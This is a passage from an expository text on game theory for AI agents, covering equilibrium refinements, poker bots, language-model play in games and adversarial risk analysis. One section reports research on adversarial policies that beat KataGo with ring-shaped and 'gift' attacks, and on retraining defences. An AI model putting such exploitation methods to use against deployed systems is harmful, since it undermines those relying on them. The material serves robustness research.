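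David Kreps and Robert Wilson solved this problem in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which adds beliefs to the strategies. Wherever an agent might have to act, it assigns a probability to each history that could have led there, and its planned action must be the best one given those beliefs and the others' strategies. The incumbent prefers to accommodate no matter which product it thinks it is facing, so the threat fails.

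On the equilibrium path, an agent's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. Its belief in a history h is P(h)/P(I), where I is everything the agent can observe and h is consistent with I. If the agent observes something that has probability zero in equilibrium, both probabilities are zero and the formula is undefined. Kreps and Wilson considered strategies that give every action positive probability. They required the agent's beliefs to be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives as these strategies approach the equilibrium.

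This condition, called consistency, is awkward to check. In *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, Cao and Dang (2025) note that Kreps himself believed "a lot of bodies are buried" in it. They found very few existing methods for computing a sequential equilibrium directly, and developed their own.

Consistency also leaves a lot of freedom, so multiple equilibria are again a problem. The effect is clearest in signalling games, where one agent has private information and another sees only the first agent's actions. Suppose the entrant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the entrant knows which. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell.

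| | Strong entrant | Weak entrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Enters, incumbent accommodates** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Enters, incumbent fights** | −1, −1 | −1, 2 |

The incumbent now wants to fight weak entrants but not strong ones. If it believes an entrant is weak with probability w, it expects 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so it should fight when w is above 2/3.

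In one sequential equilibrium, both kinds of entrant enter. The incumbent learns nothing from entry, so w stays at 1/2 and the incumbent accommodates. In another, both kinds stay out, because the incumbent would believe any entrant to be weak with probability 0.9 and would fight. This belief is consistent because weak entrants could enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, and that ratio can hold as both kinds of mistake become vanishingly rare.

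Suppose an entrant expects the first equilibrium but the incumbent plays the second. The entrant enters and loses 1. The incumbent fights and averages 0.5, but could have earned 1 by accommodating.

Theorists have proposed further limits on what agents can believe after a surprising move. A common one rules out any kind of agent that could not have gained from the move. It doesn't help here, because strong and weak entrants gain and lose the same amounts by entering. Choosing among such limits also reopens the dispute over axioms for refinements.

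### What to infer from an irrational move

In the entry game, the incumbent has to form a belief about the entrant's strength. Sometimes an agent also has to form a belief about how the other agent reasons, which causes problems for backward induction. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or continue. Aumann (1998) analyses a family of these games in *On the Centipede Game*. The four-move version has the following payoffs.

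| The game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at move 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Bob stops at move 2** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann stops at move 3** | 4 | 3 |
| **Bob stops at move 4** | 3 | 6 |
| **Nobody stops** | 6 | 5 |

Backward induction works as follows:

1. Bob is rational, so at move 4 he would stop and take 6 instead of 5.
2. Ann is rational and expects this, so at move 3 she would stop and take 4 instead of 3.
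3. Bob is rational and, at move 2, still expects Ann to reason this way, so he would stop and take 4 instead of 3.
4. Ann is rational and expects this, so she stops at move 1 and takes 2 instead of 1.

Both of them would do better if the game reached move 3, but the more serious difficulty is in step 3. Bob gets to choose at move 2 only if Ann has continued, and according to the argument, a rational Ann would not have continued. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (*Analysis*, 1999) lists several things the second player might infer. Bob might doubt that Ann is rational, that Ann thinks he is rational, or that Ann thinks he thinks she is rational, and any of these doubts can make the argument fail.

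The doubt doesn't have to be large. If Bob thinks Ann will continue again with probability q, he expects 6q + 3(1 − q) from continuing and then stopping at move 4, which is more than 4 when q is above 1/3. Likewise, Ann does better by continuing at move 1 and stopping at move 3 if she thinks Bob will continue with a probability above 1/3. A rational Ann might therefore continue in order to make Bob doubt her, in which case continuing is not a sign of irrationality.

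Trembling-hand perfection treats Ann's deviation as a slip that has no bearing on her next move, so Bob should still expect her to stop at move 3. That is reasonable if the cause is a rare random fault. But a program that continued because of a bug, or because its designer had a different theory of the game, will probably continue again.

Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that any model of a player must allow for irrational behaviour. A rational agent stays on the equilibrium path because of what it thinks would happen if it left, and if it did leave, the others would be foolish to ignore this evidence that it is irrational. Binmore defends a different Nash equilibrium of the three-move game, in which Ann stops at once but Bob would continue with probability 1/3 if he got to move. With the payoffs above, Ann expects 2 from stopping and 2 from continuing (4 × 1/3 + 1 ×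 2/3), so continuing would be just as rational as stopping.

*Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1992) imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that tells its readers how to act rationally in any strategic situation, and asks whether it could recommend anything other than backward induction. Suppose the book tells Ann to stop and she continues. Bob now knows that she hasn't followed the book, so he can't rely on it to predict what she will do at move 3. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) shows that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of the game.

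Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) gives backward induction a formal defence. It proves that if the agents' rationality is common knowledge at the start, play follows the backward-induction path. Much of the criticism of the theorem concerned its demanding definition of rationality, under which agents would choose rationally even at points they know the game will not reach.

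Aumann's 1998 paper solves the centipede game without considering what would happen after a move that rational agents don't make. It assumes only common knowledge that agents choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose this assumption allowed the game to reach move 3 but never to go further. At move 2, Bob would know that Ann was about to stop, which would give him 3. He could get 4 by stopping first, so continuing would be irrational. Similar reasoning rules out every ending except Ann stopping at move 1.

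The result assumes knowledge in a very strong sense, meaning absolute certainty about something true. Aumann warns that assigning it probability 1 is not enough. A survey chapter, *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, explains that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction but common certainty does not. Agents who are merely certain of each other's rationality can turn out to be wrong, and they must then decide what to believe instead.

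Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from the premises but objects that the model leaves out something important. This objection is hard to answer for an agent that has to choose an action. Bob never gets a turn if Aumann's assumptions hold, so if he does get one, the assumptions were false and the theorem implies nothing about what he should do. A program playing Bob still needs an action for that situation, and choosing the right one requires forecasting what Ann will do next.

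### Equilibrium strategies against other strategies

An equilibrium strategy can also fail to exploit a deviation that involves no surprising actions or unreached situations. In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose an opponent instead plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so it earns 0.25 per round. Rock earns 0 and Scissors loses 0.25. The equilibrium strategy earns the average of these three payoffs, which is 0. Equilibrium refinements can't improve on this, because they select among equilibria and this game has only one.

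The equilibrium strategy does protect the player. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is how far a worst-case opponent can push its expected payoff below the value of the game. The equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0, while a player who always chooses Paper can lose 1 per round to an opponent who switches to Scissors. If the opponent will switch with probability s, Paper earns an average of 0.25(1 − s) − s, which is positive only when s is below 1/5. An agent can also compromise between safety and a higher payoff, as a later section explains.

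A player using an equilibrium strategy can still gain from some of an opponent's mistakes. Suppose we add a fourth action, Pass, to Rock-Paper-Scissors, and it loses to the other three. The equilibrium player never passes and wins 1 whenever the opponent does, without having to predict it. But playing Rock too often doesn't lower the opponent's expected payoff against the equilibrium strategy, because Rock is one of the actions the equilibrium uses.

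Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may give an agent very little protection. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium strategy earns only 0.875 against a partner who always hunts hares, and always choosing Stag earns 0. Hare is safe because of its own payoffs, not because it belongs to an equilibrium.

### How poker programs handle bets outside their plan

Poker programs can face situations that their planned strategy doesn't cover. Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly, so programs solve a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. The resulting overall plan is called a blueprint. Opponents can make bets that the simplified game leaves out, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) points out that the best response to such a bet is undefined.

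Earlier programs rounded an unplanned bet to a nearby one in the blueprint, so they might treat a $101 bet as $100. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) presents a method that instead solves a new, more detailed game starting from the opponent's actual bet. This is difficult because the program can't see the opponent's cards, and which cards are likely depends on what the opponent would have done with other cards.

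A coin-toss game shows the difficulty. Player 1 sees how a fair coin lands and then either sells it or plays. Selling is worth 0.5 to player 1 if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time, which makes selling and playing equally good for player 1 whichever way the coin landed. If we swap the two selling values, player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time. Player 2's right strategy therefore depends on what selling would have been worth, even though player 2 guesses only when player 1 has not sold.

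A player who assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far can be exploited. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 chooses to play three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. If player 2 assumes that player 1 is following the blueprint, player 2 gives heads a probability of 60 percent after player 1 chooses to play, and so always guesses heads. Player 1 can then sell on every heads and play on every tails, averaging 0.75 instead of the 0 it would average against player 2's best strategy.

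Brown and Sandholm's safer methods don't rely on a single belief about the opponent's cards. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program estimates what the opponent could have earned by staying within the plan. It then looks for a reply that leaves the opponent no better off for having made the unexpected bet, whatever its hand.

To test this, they removed one bet size from a program's plan for a smaller form of poker and let the opponent use it. They measured exploitability per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet). With rounding, exploitability was 1,465. Solving a new game each time reduced it to between 119 and 150, depending on the method. The shortcut did reasonably well here, at 148, but not in a different test, where the programs re-solved to correct for having grouped similar hands together. There, the shortcut raised exploitability from about 41 to 397, while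 their best method lowered it to about 9.

Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built with these techniques, played 120,000 hands against four top professionals in January 2017 and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. It re-solved the game when play reached the third betting round and again after every later bet by its opponent.

Re-solving fills gaps in a plan, but it doesn't find the most profitable reply to a particular opponent. A program that solved rock-paper-scissors afresh every round would still earn 0 on average against an opponent who plays Rock too often.

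### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs are far stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started the first two games with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

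Much weaker opponents have beaten the Go program KataGo by playing strangely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet loses to amateurs. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the adversary captures it. The attack also worked on other leading programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

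The adversary is a best-response planner. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict replies during search, which made its forecasts very accurate. An equilibrium strategy could not be exploited this way, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game. KataGo's losses are therefore evidence that self-play had not found an equilibrium, even though it had produced a superhuman player. Like the incumbent that never faces an entrant, KataGo had little experience of positions that rarely arise in self-play.

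Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They measured KataGo's search effort in visits, the number of positions it examines before a move, and estimated that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

KataGo's developers had tried the simplest repair, starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but new versions of the attack still worked. One beat the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its success rate was only 27 percent at 65,536 visits. The developers then added positions from the newer attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games even at 65,536 visits.

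They also found a different weakness, which their "gift attack" exploits. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

In the second repair, KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had already seen, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defence, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

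The third repair replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players but lost 78 percent of its games to an adapted attack at 65,536 visits. The original network design was therefore not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation.

These results come from older networks. Training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, and KataGo added stronger networks in March and April 2026. The published win rates therefore don't measure how often the current program would lose.

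Ke Jie, a leading Go player who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, thinks the problem remains. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports a livestream in which he said that people can now beat the strongest programs with messy, apparently stupid moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This matches the earlier attacks, but it is a player's remark and not a controlled test of a particular version.

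Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against enough different attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which in their arms race took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, and defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

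## Whether to start from equilibrium or from a forecast of the others

The adversary that beat KataGo started from a forecast of its opponent's moves and never looked for an equilibrium. In 1982, *Management Science* published a dispute about whether rational agents should always work this way. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that an agent needs only a forecast and its own payoffs. John Harsanyi replied that this ignores important information when the agent knows that the other players are rational and expect each other to be.

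### The exchange in Management Science

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey 1982, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) opens with a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, insist on treating probability as a long-run frequency. If that were the only kind of probability, an agent that meets a stranger once could hardly assign a probability to the stranger's action. On the subjective view, a probability measures the agent's own confidence, so the agent can always have a conjecture about what the stranger will do.

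Their next premise is that a rational agent maximises its expected payoff given its conjecture, just as it would if it were uncertain about the weather. They then observe that no standard of rationality determines which conjecture the agent should hold. The agent should use whatever evidence it has about what the others want, whether they maximise anything, and whether they think the agent does, since these are all questions of fact. The agent therefore does not need a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium, and several agents can all be rational in this sense without reaching an equilibrium.

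On this view, the number of players and whether the game is zero-sum matter less, because the agent does the same calculation in each case. Whether the game is repeated matters more, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. Kadane and Larkey also accused game theorists of confusing advice with prediction, a charge they pursued in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*. A theory of what hunters ought to do is not in itself evidence about what a particular hunter will do.

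Harsanyi's reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, defends solution concepts as an account of what it means to act rationally when everyone expects everyone else to act rationally. An agent that rejects them ignores the information that the others are rational and expect it to be rational too. The reply also makes the weaker claim that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

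The stronger claim rests on a view Harsanyi had held since the 1960s. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, quotes him as writing that game theory cannot take the players' expectations as given, because one of its main problems is to decide which expectations intelligent players can rationally hold. Harsanyi thought the payoffs determine these expectations, so two rational players who know the payoffs have only one reasonable forecast of each other.

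Spohn, a philosopher who sides with the forecasters, disagrees with this. He argues that beliefs are rational only relative to evidence, and he knows of no principle of inductive reasoning that leads from a table of payoffs to a particular set of probabilities. He makes the same objection to the tracing procedure, which moves each player's initial forecast towards an equilibrium. If a player's initial forecast was well-informed, he sees no reason for the player to change it without new evidence, and the procedure provides none.

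Roth (1983) soon added empirical results to the discussion in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused mainly on bidding and proposed models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of the situation and partly to other things.

Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, tried to reconcile the two sides. Harsanyi's models of games with private information assume that the players' beliefs fit a single shared prior, which a subjectivist has no obvious reason to accept. Nau instead supposes that the players reveal their probabilities and payoffs through the bets they are willing to take, and requires that nobody can make a sure profit by betting against the group. Suppose one hunter would pay 0.8 for a ticket worth 1 if it snows, and the other would sell such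 a ticket for 0.4. An outsider who trades with both gains 0.4 whatever the weather. Ruling out such profits implies a shared prior and a form of equilibrium in which, unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions need not be statistically independent. The requirement is less compelling when the players are two programs that never offer anyone a bet.

### What knowledge of rationality rules out

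We can test Harsanyi's reply by asking how much an agent learns from knowing that the others are rational. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce answered this in separate papers in 1984. Their procedure starts with all actions and repeatedly deletes those that are not a best response to any conjecture about the others' remaining actions, until no more can be deleted. The surviving actions, called rationalizable, are those an agent might choose if the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge.

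In some games, a planner can reach the equilibrium by assuming only that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In Cournot competition, for example, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce x and y and earn x(15 − x − y) and y(15 − x − y). The first firm's best response is then (15 − y)/2, and the second's is (15 − x)/2. Neither firm should produce more than 7.5, the best response to a rival that produces nothing. A firm that knows its rival will stay within this limit should produce at least 3.75, the best response to 7.5. If both firms produce at least 3.75, neither should produce more than 5.625, and so neither should produce less than about 4.69. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range to 5, the equilibrium output.

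With three firms, the argument stops after its first step. Each firm still produces at most 7.5, but its two rivals together might produce anything from 0 to 15, so every output from 0 to 7.5 remains a best response to some total in that range.

In the stag hunt, neither Stag nor Hare can be deleted, because each is a best response to some conjecture about the partner. A rational hunter can therefore assign any probability between 0 and 1 to its partner choosing Stag. Two rational hunters can also choose different actions, if one chooses Stag because it expects a partner who expects Stag and the other chooses Hare because it expects a partner who expects Hare.

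Spohn points out that the same thing happens in zero-sum games with only one equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on the stag hunt's having several. The following game works like his example. Charlie wants a high number and Lucy wants a low one.

| | Lucy: left | Lucy: middle | Lucy: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charlie: top** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Charlie: centre** | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Charlie: bottom** | 1 | 0 | 4 |

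The equilibrium is top and left, but Charlie can choose centre because he expects Lucy to choose middle. Lucy would choose middle if she expected Charlie to choose bottom, Charlie would choose bottom if he expected Lucy to choose right, and Lucy would choose right if she expected Charlie to choose centre. The chain of reasons returns to centre, and each choice in it is rational given what the player expects. All six actions are rationalizable.

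Harsanyi was right that the players' rationality is useful information for a forecast. A forecaster who is sure the players are rational should give no weight to actions a rational player would never take. But using that information does not require a solution concept, and in many games it leaves most of the agent's uncertainty in place. To reach equilibrium, the players must know more about each other than that they are rational.

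### When conjectures must form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions on what agents know that are sufficient for Nash equilibrium. They treat an agent's mixed strategy as the others' beliefs about what it will do, so no agent has to randomise. An agent "knows" something here if it assigns it probability 1. If rational agents each know what the others will do, their actions form an equilibrium by definition.

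The first theorem in "Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) covers two agents who are uncertain about each other's actions. Each agent has a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the other's actions. If each agent knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses φ₁ for the first agent's conjecture about the second, and φ₂ for the second's conjecture about the first. If φ₂ gives an action positive probability, the second agent thinks the first might choose it. The second agent also knows that the first is rational, what its payoffs are and that its conjecture is φ₁, so the action must be a best response to φ₁. By the same argument, every action that φ₁ gives positive probability is a best response to φ₂. If we read φ₂ as the first agent's mixed strategy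 and φ₁ as the second's, each strategy uses only best responses to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

For two agents, one layer of knowledge is enough for equilibrium, although game theorists had often written as though it depended on common knowledge, which has endless layers of knowing that others know. The theorem is about the agents' conjectures, not their actions. If each hunter gives the other a 7/8 chance of choosing Stag, their conjectures are in equilibrium, but both actions are then best responses, so the hunters may still choose different actions.

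With three or more agents, mutual knowledge is no longer enough. The second theorem requires that the agents share a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. They must also have mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of one another's rationality, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Then, for each agent, all the others hold the same conjecture about what that agent will do, and these shared conjectures form an equilibrium.

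In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins otherwise. Matt, whose choice doesn't affect them, chooses between West, which gives him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, and East, which always gives him 2. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so West is worth 1.5 on average and Matt chooses East. But Matt may think that each coin is equally likely to show either side and also that the coins match three times in four, which makes West worth 2.25 to him. All the players are rational and agree on the probabilities of each player's choices taken individually, but their conjectures are not in equilibrium because Matt thinks the other two players' choices are correlated. The example can satisfy every condition of the theorem except common knowledge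 of the conjectures, which are only mutually known.

The assumption that an agent knows another's conjecture is a strong one. An agent can often guess what others want, since most firms want profit and most footballers want to score, but a conjecture is harder to guess because it depends on what the other agent has seen and how it interprets it. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what the salesman expects of her because she knows which customer statistics he has read, but they say they do not want to make too much of the example.

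The stag hunt shows how strong the condition is. If a hunter thinks its partner is 60 percent likely to choose Stag, its best response is Hare. A partner who knew this conjecture would be certain of Hare and choose Hare too. If the first hunter knew that, its conjecture would be 0 percent. The only conjectures that both hunters can hold and know each other to hold are 0, 87.5 and 100 percent, which correspond to the three equilibria. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a hunter that puts the chance at 60 percent, or most agents who meet strangers.

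Spohn, who had proved a version of the two-player result in 1982, considers whether an agent could infer the missing knowledge. Charlie might argue that Lucy knows roughly what evidence he has about her, so she can work out his conjecture, and he can work out hers. By the theorem, the conjectures must then be the equilibrium ones. Spohn finds this "a bit fishy" because Charlie assumed that Lucy could work out his conjecture from knowing his evidence, but he arrives at the conjecture without using any evidence.

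### What equilibrium adds to a forecast

Kadane and Larkey's rule applies only once an agent has a forecast, and none of this explains where to get one. An agent with a long record of its partner's behaviour can start from that record. If an agent has no record, or its records come from a game whose payoffs have since changed, an equilibrium may be the best guess available. This is Harsanyi's weaker claim, and the objections to his stronger claim do not refute it.

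Equilibrium is also a useful check on a forecast from another source. Suppose one of two Cournot firms expects its rival to produce 3.75, as it has for years, and plans to produce the best response, 5.625. If the rival foresees this, it will best-respond by producing about 4.69, and the forecast will be wrong. Only a forecast of 5, the equilibrium output, would still be correct if the rival foresaw the firm's plan. A firm that expects something else should be able to explain what the rival does not know, does not notice or does not care about. There is often a good explanation, such as habit, but an agent that cannot find one has probably underestimated its rival.

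In two-player zero-sum games, playing the equilibrium strategy is also safe. If Charlie expects Lucy to choose middle and so chooses centre, he gets 4 if she does but 0 if she chooses right. Top guarantees him 2. A forecaster with little confidence in its forecast can also choose top, but only because of the payoffs, as with Hare in the stag hunt.

Equilibrium is a better guess for some players than for others. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments on games where equilibrium requires randomising. In these experiments, the average behaviour of a group is often close to equilibrium, but individuals depart from it. Tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer. A later section examines how this kind of experience can make players' conjectures about others match how those others behave.

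### Whether AI agents play equilibrium

The evidence on language models gives a forecaster little reason to assume equilibrium play. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two games, each in a separate session. In one, the agents bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids x₁ against x₂ receives the fraction x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and pays its bid. If the resource is worth 2 to each agent, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, and each nets 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but nets 0.9.

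When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff for the current round only, they best-responded, and repeated play led to the equilibrium. When the prompt mentioned several rounds, they tended to change their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on how they had started. A third prompt produced cooperation, with bids falling far below the equilibrium. But this prompt explained that everyone gains if all the bids fall together, told the agent to try a low bid as a signal, and advised it to match low bids and punish exploitation. The result shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but gives much less evidence about whether it would think of one.

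Yao and colleagues also report runs of the two-firm Cournot game described above. Both agents began at the equilibrium output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, raising each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28.1. When the experimenters made the opponent produce 5.625, the agent raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back.

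Cooperation weakened near the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25. The equilibrium output is 5, but 5.25 is the best response to 4.5, so the agent seems to have expected its rival to repeat its last move. If the agents had treated their rationality as common knowledge and reasoned backwards from the last round, they would have produced 5 in every round.

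Yao and colleagues describe the cooperation as a growing weight on the other agent's payoff, which they infer from each choice. An agent that produces 4 when its rival produces 5 behaves as if it cared 40 percent as much about its rival's profit as about its own. When both produce 3.75, the weight is 100 percent. On this reading, the agents may be best-responding to payoffs that differ from the ones in the prompt. The weight is hard to forecast because it depends on circumstances. It collapsed when the other side defected, and in larger groups the agents behaved erratically if they could see only the total output, even though only the total affects their profit. When one agent valued production much more than the other, both best-responded to the payoffs in the prompt.

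*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even more complete departure from equilibrium. Three larger models, answering without first reasoning, cooperated in all 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can be rational in a repeated game, but the equilibrium of a single round is for both players to defect.

A model may also fail to play an equilibrium because it can't find one. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on zero-sum games, some of them textbook games with familiar names and others with payoffs drawn at random. The model had no trouble with the textbook games. For each random game, it proposed a strategy for each player, and an attempt succeeded if the two strategies' average exploitability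 was below a tenth of the payoff range. With four attempts per game, the model succeeded in 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Picking the single action with the best worst case succeeded in 72, 74 and 28 percent, respectively. The model did worse when it was shown solved examples.

Training on solved games with two or three actions raised the model's success rate in games with five to 61 percent. Training it instead on a reward for low exploitability, without showing it any solutions, gave an average of 37 percent, with individual training runs ranging from 14 to 58 percent. These figures are for a small model working unaided. An agent that can run code could solve all of these games exactly, since finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a routine calculation. Still, the small model's results are a reason not to infer from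 a model's fluency about the prisoner's dilemma that it has computed the equilibrium of a game it has never seen.

Foster tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a lopsided version of matching pennies. In one variant, the prizes in dollars are as follows, with Row's first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
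| **Row: Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time despite the large prize, because Row's mixture has to make Column indifferent and Column's prizes are symmetric. Column chooses Left only one time in eight. With reasoning switched on, each of the six models Foster tested chose Top as Row in at least 95 percent of its replies to games with prizes in these proportions. In an earlier experiment, people chose Top 96 percent of the time.

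Choosing Top 95 percent of the time is a mistake by the standard of equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit it. A Column player that expects it should always choose Right, which earns $19.50 on average, compared with about $18.40 for the equilibrium mixture. In practice, though, whether Top is a mistake depends on the opponent. GPT-6 Luna, playing as Column, chose Left 23 percent of the time. Against Luna, a Row player that naively goes for the big prize by choosing Top earns about $26.20 on average, compared with $21.90 for the equilibrium mixture and $17.70 for Bottom.

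The models were also predictable in ways unrelated to payoffs. When Row's prize for matching on Top equalled its prize for matching on Bottom, making the game symmetric, each of the three commercial models playing as Row picked whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 replies. Access to a random-number generator made the models much better at following stated probabilities, but most remained exploitable in the game. Foster's prompts listed the earnings without telling the models to maximise them, so an explicit instruction to do so might change the results.

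### Forecasting an adversary

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a method for planning from a forecast of the opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes it as an alternative to game theory in which the analyst puts subjective probabilities on the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning. The analyst solves the problem for one side only and treats the opponent's decision as what decision analysis calls a chance event, as *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains with two rival bidders. The opponent need not share the analyst's probabilities or even know them.

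*Insider threat modeling* (2019) contrasts the method with conventional risk analysis, which is also done from one side's point of view but can't represent an opponent who thinks strategically. A small example shows the difference. A firm would lose 20 in a break-in. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.5 if the firm buys a protection system for 4. An attempt costs the attacker 3, and the firm thinks the attacker's gain from success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

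The firm first solves the attacker's problem. Without protection, an attempt is worthwhile if 0.8 times the gain exceeds 3, which has a probability of 62.5 percent, so the firm expects to lose 0.625 × 0.8 × 20 = 10. With protection, the gain must exceed 6, so the chance of an attempt falls to 40 percent and the expected loss to 4. Adding the price of the system brings the total to 8, which is less than 10, so the firm should buy it. An analyst who took the attack rate of 62.5 percent from past records and assumed it would stay the same would put the total cost with protection at 10.25 and advise against buying the system.

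The attacker doesn't have to be fully rational either. If the firm thinks half of all attackers would not notice the protection, the chance of an attempt becomes about 51 percent and the total cost about 9.1, so the system is still worth buying.

The calculation is easy because the attacker can see the protection before deciding. If the attacker can't see it, the firm also has to forecast what the attacker expects the firm to do, and that expectation may depend on what the attacker thinks the firm expects. The analyst has to stop this chain of expectations at some point, and the forecast will depend on which point they choose.

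## Planning a best response with models of other agents

In the break-in example, each side made one decision. An agent that interacts with others for longer must keep revising its forecast, and its own actions can change what the others know and do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's I-POMDP extends a standard method of planning under uncertainty to this case, building on Kadane and Larkey's idea of best-responding to a forecast.

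### Planning for a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent acting in a world whose state s it cannot see. When the agent takes action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The agent keeps a belief b, which is a probability distribution over states, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

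b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief captures everything in past observations that matters for the future, so a plan only has to assign an action to each belief.

In the tiger game, a standard example, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a prize. The agent can open a door, for a reward of 10 if it finds the prize and −100 if it meets the tiger. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it then hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time.

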